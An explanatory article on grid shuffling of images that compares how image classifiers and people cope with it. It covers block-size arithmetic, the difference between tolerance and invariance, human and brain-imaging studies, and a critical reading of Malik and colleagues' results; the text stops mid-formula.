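# Image classifiers that ignore grid shuffling and other changes that people find disruptive

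## What does grid shuffling do to an image, and what counts as ignoring it?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed list of classes, such as "golf ball" or "church". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Nearly all classifiers in current use are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Grid shuffling tests a classifier by cutting an image into equal square blocks and putting them back in random order, with the content of each block unchanged. This removes much of what people use to recognise the object, but very little of what some networks use. Researchers have taken that difference as evidence about whether networks and people classify images in the same way.

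During training, the network processes labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that the correct class scores higher. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can fit images perfectly even when the labels are random, so high accuracy on the training images (training accuracy) proves little. Test accuracy, the share of right answers on images not used in training, is more useful. Random guessing would give a test accuracy of 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Most training also uses data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images (mirrored, cropped, recoloured) with their original labels.

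A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position and combines the results layer by layer, so a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it, grows with depth. ResNet-50, with 50 layers, is the standard example. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. This exchange ignores the order of the patches, so designers add a position embedding to each one to mark its location. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested models that divide an image 224 pixels wide and high into 196 patches of 16 pixels per side.

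### Cutting up a 320-pixel image

A grid shuffle divides an image into a grid of blocks and rearranges the blocks at random. Every pixel is still there, so the overall colours do not change. Anything that fits inside one block also stays intact, such as the texture of fur, a patch of sky, or perhaps a whole eye. But the shuffle breaks up the outline of any object larger than a block and disrupts the relations between parts, such as eyes above a mouth or wheels under a car body. It also creates straight seams between blocks that were not neighbours before, and each seam can look like an edge.

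How much of this happens depends on the size of the blocks. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (Malik, Crowder and Mingolla, 2022), which introduced the set of transformations described below, used images of 320 × 320 pixels and four block sizes. The following numbers come from simple counting.

| Block side (pixels) | Blocks | Possible orders | Neighbouring pixel pairs separated, per row | 7 × 7 pixel windows that a seam crosses |
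|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 256 | about 10⁵⁰⁷ | 15 of 319 (4.7%) | 49% |
| 40 | 64 | about 10⁸⁹ | 7 of 319 (2.2%) | 25% |
| 80 | 16 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 3 of 319 (0.9%) | 11% |
| 160 | 4 | 24 | 1 of 319 (0.3%) | 4% |

Blocks of 40 × 40 pixels divide a 320 × 320 image into 64 pieces, which can be ordered in 64! ways, a number with 90 digits. Hardly any of those orders resembles the original picture. But a row of 320 pixels contains 319 neighbouring pairs, and the shuffle can separate only the 7 that straddle a block boundary. The same is true of columns. Even among windows of 7 × 7 pixels, the size of the filters in ResNet-50's first layer, three out of four cross no block boundary.

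Grid shuffling does little to the arrangement of pixels within a few pixels of each other, but it destroys almost all of the arrangement at the scale of the object. Of all pairs of pixels that lie 10 apart in a row, 77% share a block and so stay together. At 20 apart the figure is 53%, and at 40 or more it is zero. The chance that a given block keeps the same block on its right is 1 in 72, so on average fewer than one of the 56 side-by-side pairs of blocks survives.

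Shuffling very large blocks can also leave the image unchanged. Four blocks have 24 possible orders, one of which is the original image, so a random shuffle changes nothing about 4% of the time unless the experimenter excludes that order.

The effect of block size depends on image size, so two experiments that both shuffle 64 blocks can preserve very different amounts of local information. An earlier paper, *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations* (Crowder and Malik, 2022), used images only 32 pixels wide, with blocks of 4, 8 and 16 pixels. The 4-pixel blocks give the same 8 × 8 grid and the same 64! orders as 40-pixel blocks in the larger image. But they separate 7 of the 31 neighbouring pairs of pixels in each row, or 23% instead of 2%, and each block has only 16 pixels in total, which leaves room for very little texture.

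Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much texture and shape survive when 800 ImageNet images are shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid. Their texture score, which combines local variation in brightness with the amount of fine detail, stayed at 1.000 of its value for the intact images. Their shape score, which compares edges in the two versions place by place, fell to 0.176. This score counts an eye as lost when its block moves, even though the eye is still whole. It therefore mostly measures displacement, and its fall does not mean that 82% of the shape information is gone. Burgert and colleagues note that shuffling does not remove every shape cue.

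They also tried to measure how much damage the seams do alone. They shuffled an image, cut out strips two pixels wide along the block boundaries, and pasted the strips onto the intact original, which gave it the grid lines of a shuffled image but left every part in place. On an 8 × 8 grid, a ResNet-50 with only basic data augmentation kept 54% of its original accuracy on these images and 7% on fully shuffled ones. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 91% and 35%. The strips also interrupt some real contours, so this does not cleanly measure the effect of false edges. Still, the lines alone clearly disrupt the older network a lot, so the loss of arrangement cannot explain all of the fall in accuracy after a grid shuffle.

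### Other ways to scramble an image

Burgert and colleagues call grid shuffling "patch shuffle", but *PatchShuffle Regularization* (2017) uses nearly the same name for a training method that does almost the opposite. It leaves the blocks where they are and scrambles the pixels inside them.

Malik and colleagues define both, along with several related changes. Pixel shuffling over the whole image moves each pixel to a random place with a set probability. At a probability of 0.5, about half the pixels stay put and the object is still visible through the noise. At 1.0, only the collection of colours remains. Pixel shuffling inside blocks keeps each pixel within its own square. With blocks of 40 × 40 pixels and full shuffling, the image becomes an 8 × 8 mosaic of speckled squares that keeps the coarse layout but loses details such as fur and eyes. If the blocks are then shuffled too, the image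 only preserves which 1,600 pixels belonged together in each block.

Two further transformations replace the squares with segments. An algorithm groups adjoining, similar pixels into 8, 16 or 64 segments, whose borders tend to run along the borders of objects. The first transformation shuffles the pixels within each segment, which destroys texture but leaves much of the outline. The second moves each segment's scrambled pixels into another segment. Because segments differ in size, Malik and colleagues drop surplus pixels when the destination is too small and repeat some when it is too large. This is the only transformation in the set that changes which pixels the image contains.

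Finally, flattening separates the red, green and blue values and lays out each color row by row in a single line of 102,400 numbers. It isn't random, and it loses no information, because anyone who knows the image's width can rebuild it. Pixels that were side by side mostly stay together, but pixels that were one above the other end up 320 places apart. A standard network needs an extra input layer to accept an image in this form.

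Each of the random transformations can use the same permutation for every image or a different one for each. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* uses "shuffled pixels" for the first case and "random pixels" for the second. In an experiment with ResNet-50 on handwritten digits, *Position* (2025) reports a test error of 2.2% on unshuffled images, 6.0% with a single shared permutation of the pixels, and 46.0% with independent random permutations. With a shared permutation, each location still carries the same kind of information in every image, and training can adapt to that.

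*MLP-Mixer* (2021) tested a fixed shuffle, which reorders the patches, and the pixels inside them, in the same way for every image. Its network, which uses neither convolution nor self-attention, learned equally well from scratch with or without the shuffle, while ResNet's performance dropped. The paper describes this as invariance to input permutations. However, an ordinary grid shuffle draws a new order for each image, and the result does not imply that the trained network would give the same answer after one.

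### Tolerance, learnability and invariance

Claims that a network "ignores" shuffling usually rest on one of three different findings.

One way a network can ignore shuffling is to stay accurate on shuffled images after training only on intact ones. Naseer and colleagues report that vision transformers kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks did when the order of the parts changed. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), transformers classified shuffled images that people often could not recognise, with accuracy far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

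A network trained on shuffled images can classify other shuffled images. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to tell which image generator had produced a picture. When trained and tested on shuffled pictures, the network was right 99.43% of the time with 32-pixel blocks and 92.49% with 8-pixel blocks. The blocks alone therefore hold enough information to separate these classes, and this network can learn to extract it. The result doesn't show how a network trained on intact images behaves, since that network has different weights.

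Qin and colleagues trained a vision transformer only on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about 5 percentage points below the same design with ordinary training.

Neither result amounts to invariance, which means that the network gives the same output for an image and its shuffled version. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) writes this condition for a permutation-invariant model as *F*(*X*) = *F*(π(*X*)). Some designs satisfy it exactly. If a network scores each block separately and adds up the scores, the sum is the same for all 64! orders, so no test is necessary. A vision transformer without position embeddings comes close to this if each block is exactly one patch. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) proves that if the patches enter in a different order, the exchange step returns the same vectors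 in that different order. Averaging those vectors then gives the same result for every order.

For other networks, invariance has to be measured, and accuracy is a poor way to measure it. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) classes accuracy-based measures as indirect because they record how often the answer is right without examining the internal processing. Accuracy can also stay the same when the answers change. A network that is right on 80% of intact images and 80% of shuffled ones may be right on both versions of only 60% of the images.

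Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, showed how wide the gap between accuracy and invariance can be, using rotation instead of shuffling. They trained small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations. One network had invariance to these rotations built into its first layer and reached 94.6% accuracy. Another learned only from rotated copies (data augmentation) and reached 94.0%. Half the squared distance between the raw class scores before and after rotation was 0 for the built-in design and 98.6 for the augmented network. The researchers also mapped which pixels had most influenced each answer and turned the maps back to a common orientation. The maps' similarity was 1.00 for the built-in design and 0.17 for the augmented network. The augmented network had largely learned to recognize digits separately in each orientation.

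A third network, penalized during training for any change in its scores, reduced the error to 0.02, but its accuracy fell to 87.9%. Invariance can therefore rise while accuracy falls, and a program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly invariant. Experiments on grid shuffles are needed to tell whether networks that cope with them show the same pattern, but there too, high invariance doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Naseer and colleagues describe their transformers as having high "permutation invariance", but their accuracy curves establish only tolerance.

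A network can also tolerate a grid shuffle, in the sense that its answer stays correct, even if it uses the arrangement of the parts. Suppose a network adds up evidence from local features and from arrangement. For a certain photograph of a dog, local features such as fur give "dog" 3 points and the arrangement gives it 1 more, while "cat" gets 2 points. The softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, converts these totals to an 88% probability of "dog". A grid shuffle removes the point for arrangement, which lowers the probability to 73%, but the network still answers "dog". For a second photograph with less distinctive fur, where local features give "dog" only 1.5 points, the same network would be right on the intact image and wrong on the shuffled one. If most of the test set resembles the first photograph, shuffling will hardly change the network's accuracy.

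Tolerance of shuffling shows that a network didn't need the arrangement of parts for those decisions. It cannot show that the network lacks what psychologists call configural processing, which *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes as any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects how the system represents an object's appearance or identity. Qin and colleagues infer from high accuracy on shuffled images that vision transformers "heavily rely" on the features that survive. Their test supports this only for shuffled images, where little else is left, and the same network may use other features as well when the image is intact.

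*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) tests networks both with grid shuffles and with images whose shape and texture point to different classes. It treats the two tests as complementary, because knowing which cue a network prefers when they conflict is not enough to tell which cue it depends on. Finding out whether a network uses arrangement at all would require changing the arrangement while holding the pieces and seams constant, then checking whether the output changes.

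## How well do people recognise shuffled images?

In "Perceiving Real-World Scenes" (*Science*, 1972), Irving Biederman briefly showed people photographs of everyday scenes and asked them to identify one object, whose position he marked with a cue. He left some scenes intact and cut others into six sections, which he rearranged without moving the section that contained the cued object. People identified the object less accurately in the rearranged scenes, even when they knew beforehand where to look and what to look for.

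Biederman's sections were large, so the object usually stayed whole and only its surroundings changed. His result therefore shows that a coherent scene helps people identify an object at a glance. It doesn't show whether people can recognise an image whose own parts have moved, which is what matters for comparisons with image classifiers. Researchers later tested this more directly by cutting whole scenes into many small blocks, shuffling the blocks and asking people what kind of scene they saw.

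### Landscapes in a hundred pieces

Vogel, Schwaninger and colleagues (2006), in *Categorization of natural scenes*, asked people to sort 250 landscape photographs, each shown for four seconds, into coasts, rivers and lakes, forests, plains, and mountains. The researchers left out pictures with man-made things or distinct objects, because a single boat could have revealed the category.

Eleven people saw the intact images. Another eleven saw them shuffled on a 10 × 10 grid, with a new random order for each viewer. A third group of eleven saw blurred grey versions, which keep the horizon and the layout of light and dark areas but lose colour and fine texture. The researchers drew grid lines over every picture, including the intact ones, so the lines cannot explain the differences between groups.

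People were right on 89.7% of the intact images, 72.7% of the shuffled ones and 71.6% of the blurred ones. Guessing would give 20%, so their margin over guessing was about three quarters as large for shuffled images as for intact ones. In a pilot experiment with images that were both blurred and shuffled, accuracy fell to 23%. Accuracy varied widely between classes.

| Class | Intact | Shuffled | Blurred |
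|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 91.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Plains | 92.7% | 87.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountains | 90.6% | 73.4% | 81.0% |
| Coasts | 90.4% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Rivers and lakes | 82.9% | 36.8% | 53.9% |

Shuffling made almost no difference to how well people recognised forests, presumably because a block of foliage suggests a forest wherever it lies. A block of water is more ambiguous because it could belong to a sea, a river or a lake, and the water's outline often shows which. People mistook shuffled rivers and lakes for mountains 23.1% of the time and for coasts 18.8% of the time. So people, too, can recognise shuffled images when local features are enough to identify the class.

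The study's design limits what these scores can show. The "correct" class of each photograph was the one that most viewers of the intact images chose, so that group was partly marked against its own answers. This probably makes the loss from shuffling look slightly larger than it is. Vogel and colleagues also picked the grid and the level of blur to make the shuffled and blurred conditions comparably hard, so the similar scores can't establish that local features and arrangement matter equally in general. Only the shuffled images kept their colour, which further complicates the comparison. A later journal version, *Categorization of Natural Scenes*, examines the role of colour.

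The blocks were also large enough for people to recognise water, rock or grass in them. Each measured 72 × 48 pixels and covered about 2.5 by 1.7 degrees of the viewer's visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length.

Vogel and colleagues used this in a computer model. They labelled each of the 25,000 blocks by hand as one of nine materials or features, such as sky, water, foliage and sand. The program counted how often each label occurred in an image and chose the class whose average counts were closest, so shuffling the blocks didn't change its answer. It was 72.8% accurate, almost exactly the human score on shuffled images, but accuracy fell to about 62% when a trained classifier replaced the hand labels. People might do something similar, by working out what each block contains and then what kind of scene has that mixture, although the matching accuracy is only weak evidence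 of this.

### Adding up votes from single blocks

Parikh, in *Recognizing Jumbled Images* (2011), examined the method as well as the accuracy. She used three collections of photographs, with 50 images per class:

- eight classes of outdoor scene: coast, forest, highway, inside city, mountain, open country, street and tall building
- eight classes of indoor scene: bathroom, bedroom, dining room, gym, kitchen, living room, cinema and staircase
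- six classes of object: aeroplane, car seen from behind, face, ketch (a kind of sailing boat), motorbike and watch.

Ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, classified each image by choosing from a list. They could look for as long as they liked. The longer side of each image was 256 pixels.

To choose a block size, Parikh assigned more than 2,600 outdoor images to different grids, from the intact image up to 64 × 64 blocks. People's accuracy dropped significantly once the grid was finer than 12 × 12 (blocks at most about 21 pixels wide), so she used that grid for outdoor scenes and objects. A similar test led her to use a 6 × 6 grid for indoor scenes, with blocks up to about 43 pixels wide. With these grids, people did far better than chance in all three collections, but significantly worse than on intact images.

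People might recognise shuffled images by mentally putting them back together, as with a jigsaw puzzle. Parikh tested this by randomly removing 108 of the 144 blocks of outdoor scenes, which should greatly reduce accuracy if people were matching edges between blocks. But when black squares replaced the missing blocks, the loss in accuracy was not statistically significant. When she instead packed the remaining 36 blocks into a 6 × 6 grid, accuracy was higher than with all 144. Parikh suspects this was because the picture filled the same area on the screen, which made each block larger. The results make reassembly unlikely, at least for outdoor scenes, where neighbouring blocks often show more of the same grass or sky.

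She then tested a simpler explanation, that each block gives weak evidence for a class and people add up the evidence. She collected ten new judgements for each block on its own, about 58,000 in total.

 

Suppose *p*(*b*, *c*) is the share of the ten viewers who assigned block *b* to class *c*. The total for a class is then

score(*c*) = *p*(1, *c*) + *p*(2, *c*) + … + *p*(36, *c*),

and the predicted answer is the class with the highest score. A person who followed this rule exactly would be invariant to grid shuffling.

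Weak evidence from single blocks can add up quickly under such a rule. If viewers choosing among eight classes assigned a typical block to the right class only 25% of the time and spread their other answers evenly, the right class would get 9 votes on average over 36 blocks, and each of the others slightly less than 4. Parikh's viewers were much worse on single blocks than on whole shuffled images, though still better than chance. They did worst on blocks from the object photographs, where many blocks showed only empty background.

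The class with the most votes matched people's answers to the whole shuffled image about as well as people matched one another, with no statistically significant difference. The vote also predicted many of their mistakes. Another rule, which took the class of the single block that viewers classified most consistently, predicted people's answers better than chance but clearly less well than the vote. People therefore seem to use evidence from many blocks rather than search for a single revealing one.

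Parikh also built a simple program that follows the voting rule. It described the colours and textures of each block with 120 numbers, matched the block to the nearest of 500 typical blocks, and looked up how often that type had occurred in each class during training. It then added up these frequencies. The program's answers matched people's answers to whole shuffled images about as well as people matched one another. On the full collections, its accuracy differed significantly from people's for indoor scenes, but not for outdoor scenes or objects. Parikh suggests that indoor scenes may require more than 500 types of block because they have greater local variety.

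Parikh concluded that computer vision already handled local features about as well as people did, and that it did much worse than people on intact images because it used arrangement poorly. She was judging the programs of 2011, before deep networks took over the field. In separate work that she discusses, however, she and a colleague found that people were much better than machines at recognising body parts from small pieces of an image. She suggests that a small piece may be enough for people to recognise a part but not a whole scene.

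The evidence for the voting rule comes from a narrow selection of images. Parikh first discarded any photograph that at least one of ten viewers misclassified when it was intact. Among the shuffled versions, she kept only those for which the most popular answer had at least twice as many votes as the second most popular. She also capped the number of images per class. These steps left 160 of the original 1,100 images: 43 outdoor scenes, 70 indoor scenes and 47 objects. People had consistently misclassified 28 of them.

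Selecting images on which people agreed made sense, because a model can't predict "the human answer" when people disagree. But the blocks in those images probably also mostly point to the same answer, which is where adding votes should work best. If people do something more elaborate with ambiguous images, this experiment could easily have missed it. Parikh also didn't run the material-counting model of Vogel and colleagues on the same photographs, so her results show that the simpler voting rule is sufficient for these images but don't rule out material counting. She presents the vote as a functional model, which is meant to reproduce people's answers, not to describe what happens in the brain.

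### What brain imaging adds

Most brain-imaging studies of this subject use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Visual information reaches the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the brain, then passes through further areas towards the temporal lobe. Cells in V1 respond to simple properties such as the orientation of an edge. Some later regions, called category-selective, respond most to particular categories, such as faces or places.

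Malach and colleagues reported in 1995 that a region on the side of the occipital lobe responds more strongly to pictures of objects than to textures. Later work found that much of the higher visual cortex also responds more strongly to intact objects than to scrambled ones. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* summarises evidence that V1 instead responds more strongly to scrambled images. The usual interpretation is that higher visual areas represent whole objects, which would fit people's difficulty with shuffled ones.

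However, scrambling an object can destroy its parts as well as their arrangement. A fine grid cuts through eyes and wheels, and another common method, which scrambles an image's wave components, leaves no recognisable parts. A weaker response might therefore reflect the loss of complex local features rather than the loss of their arrangement. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep those features intact and change only their positions.

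Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, used a neural network to generate images with features similar to those in a photograph of an object, but in scrambled positions. They could control the complexity of the matched features separately from how closely the arrangement followed the original. Unlike a grid shuffle, this method does not move exact pieces of the photograph and leaves no straight seams.

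People then saw a natural photograph alongside two scrambled, synthetic images with similar features, and easily picked the photograph as the odd one out. Jagadeesh and Gardner next tested whether the same choice could be made from brain activity by comparing the fMRI response patterns to the images. If a brain region represents natural objects differently from scrambled ones, the two scrambled images should produce similar patterns and the photograph a different one.

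Models based on responses in category-selective regions failed to pick out the real object, as did a model of the corresponding part of the macaque brain and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Noisy measurements probably don't explain the failure, because the same models could predict people's performance at telling categories apart. The responses carried plenty of information about an image's category, but little of their variation reflected whether its features were in their natural places.

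The responses still contained information about arrangement. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted them differently for each image, natural arrangements stood out more. They propose that these regions supply a large set of texture-like features, from which later processing can build whatever a task requires. In his doctoral dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), Jagadeesh suggests that attention and engagement in a task select and combine these features.

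People's behaviour was sensitive to the arrangement of the images, but their category-selective cortex was not, so a comparison between people and networks depends on which of the two is used. A network that is as insensitive to arrangement as category-selective cortex may still be unlike a person who has to choose between the images. A person's success at the task also doesn't show that each stage of their visual system keeps track of arrangement.

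Later recordings from monkeys partly support this account. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes how cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, responded to new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The cells carried information about both shape and texture, but their responses grouped objects by texture more than by shape, about as strongly as those of neural networks. This is a test of texture against shape rather than of arrangement, since an object can keep all its parts in place while its surface changes.

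Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, report more mixed results. They used two image generators, one that produces texture-like patterns and one that produces realistic objects, and a search program that kept adjusting the images to make a cell in a macaque's brain fire more. In V1, this succeeded in all 10 sessions with textures and in none with objects. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, further along the same pathway, it succeeded about as often with textures (67 of 106 sessions) as with objects (65).

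The two generators often produced images that looked different overall but shared a local feature. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird with a similar curve in its neck. Wang and Ponce conclude that the cells respond to such shared features rather than to templates of whole objects, which is close to what Jagadeesh and Gardner propose. But the cells' preference shifted from textures towards objects during each response. fMRI follows blood flow over several seconds, so it would blur these two phases. Units in the convolutional networks that Wang and Ponce tested differed from these cells, because the texture generator drove them more strongly than the object generator did at every layer, including the last.

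Behavioural work with synthetic textures fits the idea that features alone can be enough for some decisions. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people chose between two categories for images that kept only an object's texture statistics. They did better than chance for some objects even with the simplest textures, and were better at broad distinctions than fine ones.

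### Block size, viewing time and the number of classes

People can often recognise shuffled images when the grid is coarse and they are choosing from a short list of familiar scenes, but this gets harder as the blocks shrink. Parikh's viewers started to do much worse on outdoor scenes somewhere between a 12 × 12 and a 16 × 16 grid. The 196 patches of a typical vision transformer form a 14 × 14 grid, which falls inside that range. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla, who also tested people, used several grids, including a coarser 8 × 8 one. The number of blocks is only a rough guide, because recognition depends on whether a block still holds a feature that separates the classes on offer.

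Viewing time probably matters too, although neither Vogel and colleagues nor Parikh varied it. Earlier work that Parikh reviews found that people did better with overall layout than with specific details when they saw a picture very briefly, but better with details when they had time to study it. Shuffling removes the layout and leaves many of the details, so it should impair recognition most when people see the image only briefly. Parikh gave people unlimited time, so her accuracy figures are probably close to the best case for people and don't measure rapid recognition.

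The number and similarity of the classes may matter even more. With five kinds of landscape, green foliage is nearly enough to identify the right one. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a block of brown fur could come from many of them. Parikh makes the same point with car models, which she expects people to recognise only when the blocks are large. A person's 73% accuracy on five landscape classes therefore can't be compared with a network's accuracy on ImageNet. To find out whether people or networks lose more accuracy from a grid shuffle, experimenters need to give both the same images, blocks and list of answers.

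## How well do networks do after training on shuffled images?

In a study posted in 2022 and later published in *Biological Cybernetics*, Malik and colleagues gave people and networks the same shuffled images and the same list of ten possible answers. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten unrelated ImageNet classes such as golf balls, churches and parachutes. It has 9,469 training images and 3,925 test images.

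They trained a separate network of each of three designs for every transformation and setting. Including intact images, there were 34 conditions, which made 102 networks in total. They tested each network on new images transformed in the same way as its training images, so the results show how much a network can learn from shuffled images, not how a network trained on intact images performs on them.

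Two of the designs were ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, a deeper version with 101 layers. The third, VOneResNet-50, adds a fixed set of filters in front of a ResNet-50. These filters imitate cells in the brain area V1, and each responds to stripes of a particular orientation and width.

| Training and test images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VOneResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 86.2% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
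| Grid shuffle, 160-pixel blocks | 85.6% | 85.2% | 75.1% |
| Grid shuffle, 80-pixel blocks | 86.3% | 86.4% | 70.2% |
| Grid shuffle, 40-pixel blocks | 86.8% | 86.3% | 52.3% |
| Grid shuffle, 20-pixel blocks | 85.0% | 84.5% | 49.5% |

The two ordinary ResNets did about as well on shuffled images as on intact ones, even with 256 blocks in random order. With 3,925 test images, an accuracy near 86% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the small differences between block sizes mean little.

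VOneResNet-50 lost about 20 points with 40-pixel blocks and 23 with 20-pixel blocks. This may be because its first filters stay fixed during training, while an ordinary ResNet can adapt its first filters to small blocks and their seams. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation. VOneResNet-50 also scored only 4% to 5% in eight of the nine conditions that scrambled irregular segments instead of square blocks. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so there was probably a fault in training or scoring.

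### How much colour and coarse layout contribute

When Malik and colleagues shuffled every pixel across the whole image, ResNet-50 still scored 47.5% on Imagenette. This shuffle preserves only the image's mix of colours, so colour alone separates the classes fairly well. For example, a green background suggests a golf ball and a large area of blue a parachute. High accuracy after a grid shuffle is less surprising when the classes differ this much in colour.

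Two other transformations help show whether ResNet-50 can use arrangement at all. Both scramble the pixels inside each block, but only one also shuffles the blocks. The difference between the network's two scores roughly measures how much the coarse layout helps when the blocks contain little other information.

| Block side (pixels) | Pixels scrambled, blocks in place | Pixels scrambled, blocks shuffled | Difference (points) |
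|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.1% | 68.2% | 10.9 |
| 40 | 72.5% | 66.2% | 6.3 |
| 80 | 65.6% | 58.1% | 7.5 |
| 160 | 53.9% | 51.4% | 2.5 |

Moving the blocks barely lowered accuracy when they kept their detail, but lowered it by up to 11 points when they held only speckle. ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use coarse layout when local features are poor. When the blocks are intact, layout seems to add little for these ten classes beyond what the network already gets from local features such as fur, metal or grass.

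Malik and colleagues conclude more broadly that people recognise objects by their contours while networks rely on colour and texture. They base this partly on ResNet-50's score of 75.7% on flattened images, from which they infer that the network recognises objects independently of their structure. But flattening keeps most side-by-side pixels together, so the network may have recovered some of the structure.

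### The comparison with people

Malik and colleagues recruited 32 people online and excluded two. Each person practiced on 11 images with feedback, then classified 102 test images at their own pace without feedback. The test contained three images for each of the 34 conditions, and everyone saw the same ones. The researchers also ran the networks on these 102 images.

| Images | People, three shared images | ResNet-50, three shared images | ResNet-50, full test set |
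|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 67% | 86.2% |
| 160-pixel blocks | 100% | 67% | 85.6% |
| 80-pixel blocks | 100% | 67% | 86.3% |
| 40-pixel blocks | 53% | 33% | 86.8% |
| 20-pixel blocks | 33% | 0% | 85.0% |

People had no trouble with 4 or 16 blocks, but did much worse with 64 and 256. At the smallest blocks, people did better than ResNet-50 on the images that both classified, and the network got none right. ResNet-50 looks far better, with 85% against 33%, if its full test results are compared with people's scores.

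Three images per condition are too few to settle this. A network can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so one unusually hard photograph can change its score by a third. Testing thirty people makes the human average for those three photographs more precise, but the photographs may still be unrepresentative. Malik and colleagues also didn't balance the classes, so differences between block sizes could be partly due to which objects appeared.

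Across all 34 conditions, the gap between the network's two sets of scores is too large to be due to chance. ResNet-50 averaged 71% on the full test sets, so it should have classified about 72 of the 102 shared images correctly, but it got only about 40 right. (This counts two entries of "1%" as perfect scores, since 1% is impossible with three images.) Either the selected images were unusually hard for networks, or the networks received or scored them differently. People averaged 52% on these images, above the network's 39% but below its 71% on the full test sets, so whether people or the network did better overall depends on which of the network's scores is used.

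The human figures have a smaller problem. Thirty people and three images should give 90 answers per condition, but no whole number out of 90 gives the exact score for 20-pixel blocks, 32.99%. Some answers may be missing, or the averaging may have been more complicated than the paper describes.

#### Did people and networks find the same images hard?

According to the text, human performance did not correlate with the networks' performance. For grid shuffling, however, a table in the supplement gives a correlation of 0.98 between people and each of the two ordinary ResNets, and 0.81 between people and VOneResNet-50. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly. Across all transformations, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.32.

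The correlation of 0.98 between ResNet-50 and people is weak evidence of similarity, because it rests on four block sizes with three images each. It falls to about 0.28 when ResNet-50's scores on the full test sets are used instead of its scores on the shared images. The network's accuracy on the full sets hardly varied with block size, so there was little variation for the human scores to correlate with. The grid-shuffling data therefore don't show whether there is a close match with people.

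In the text, Malik and colleagues also report a significant difference in accuracy between people and networks, but their supplement gives a *p*-value of 0.12 for both ordinary ResNets over all transformations. If there were no true difference, a difference at least this large would arise about 12% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Only VOneResNet-50 differed clearly from people overall. Malik and colleagues also say that a paired test has 3 degrees of freedom because their transformations have three adjustable settings. The correct number, which sets how strict the test is, depends on how many pairs of scores there are, and would be 33 for 34 conditions.

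#### Unequal practice

The networks also had far more practice with transformed images than people did. Each network went through its 9,469 training images 70 times, or about 660,000 presentations, all with the transformation it would be tested on. People had 11 practice images for the whole study. They had a lifetime of experience with ordinary objects but almost none with shuffled ones. The study therefore compares networks that specialise in one transformation with people who are new to all of them. People might improve with thousands of practice images.

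None of the networks trained on Imagenette was tested on both intact and shuffled images. The scores of 86.2% on intact images and 86.8% on images shuffled in 40-pixel blocks come from two networks with different weights. Their similarity shows that networks can learn both tasks about equally well, but not that either network is invariant to the shuffle.

In one experiment, Malik and colleagues tested three networks trained only on intact ImageNet images, using intact and transformed pictures of bees and ants. None of the networks classified even the intact pictures correctly, so the experiment could not show whether shuffling reduces accuracy. This failure is odd, because bees and ants are both ImageNet classes, and it may reflect how the researchers set up the test.

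The researchers released no code and published the human data only in aggregate, so outsiders can't easily trace these inconsistencies. The most reliable result is the high accuracy of the ordinary ResNets on shuffled images, because it is based on thousands of test images. The comparison with people needs to be repeated with many more photographs.

### Smaller images and more classes

Shuffling hurt the networks' performance much more in the earlier study by Crowder and Malik. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. As in the later study, they trained a separate network for each condition and used the same grids.

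| Grid | Block side, Imagenette | ResNet-50, Imagenette | Block side, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | – | 86.2% | – | 47.8% |
| 2 × 2 | 160 pixels | 85.6% | 16 pixels | 44.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 80 pixels | 86.3% | 8 pixels | 35.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 40 pixels | 86.8% | 4 pixels | 29.4% |

One likely reason is that the images are small. In an 8 × 8 grid, each block of a CIFAR-100 image has only 16 pixels, too few for much texture, so shuffling removes local features as well as the arrangement of the blocks.

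The number of classes probably matters too, because the right class has to outscore every other class. Suppose each wrong class has the same chance *q* of outscoring the right one, independently of the rest. With *n* classes,

accuracy = (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1).

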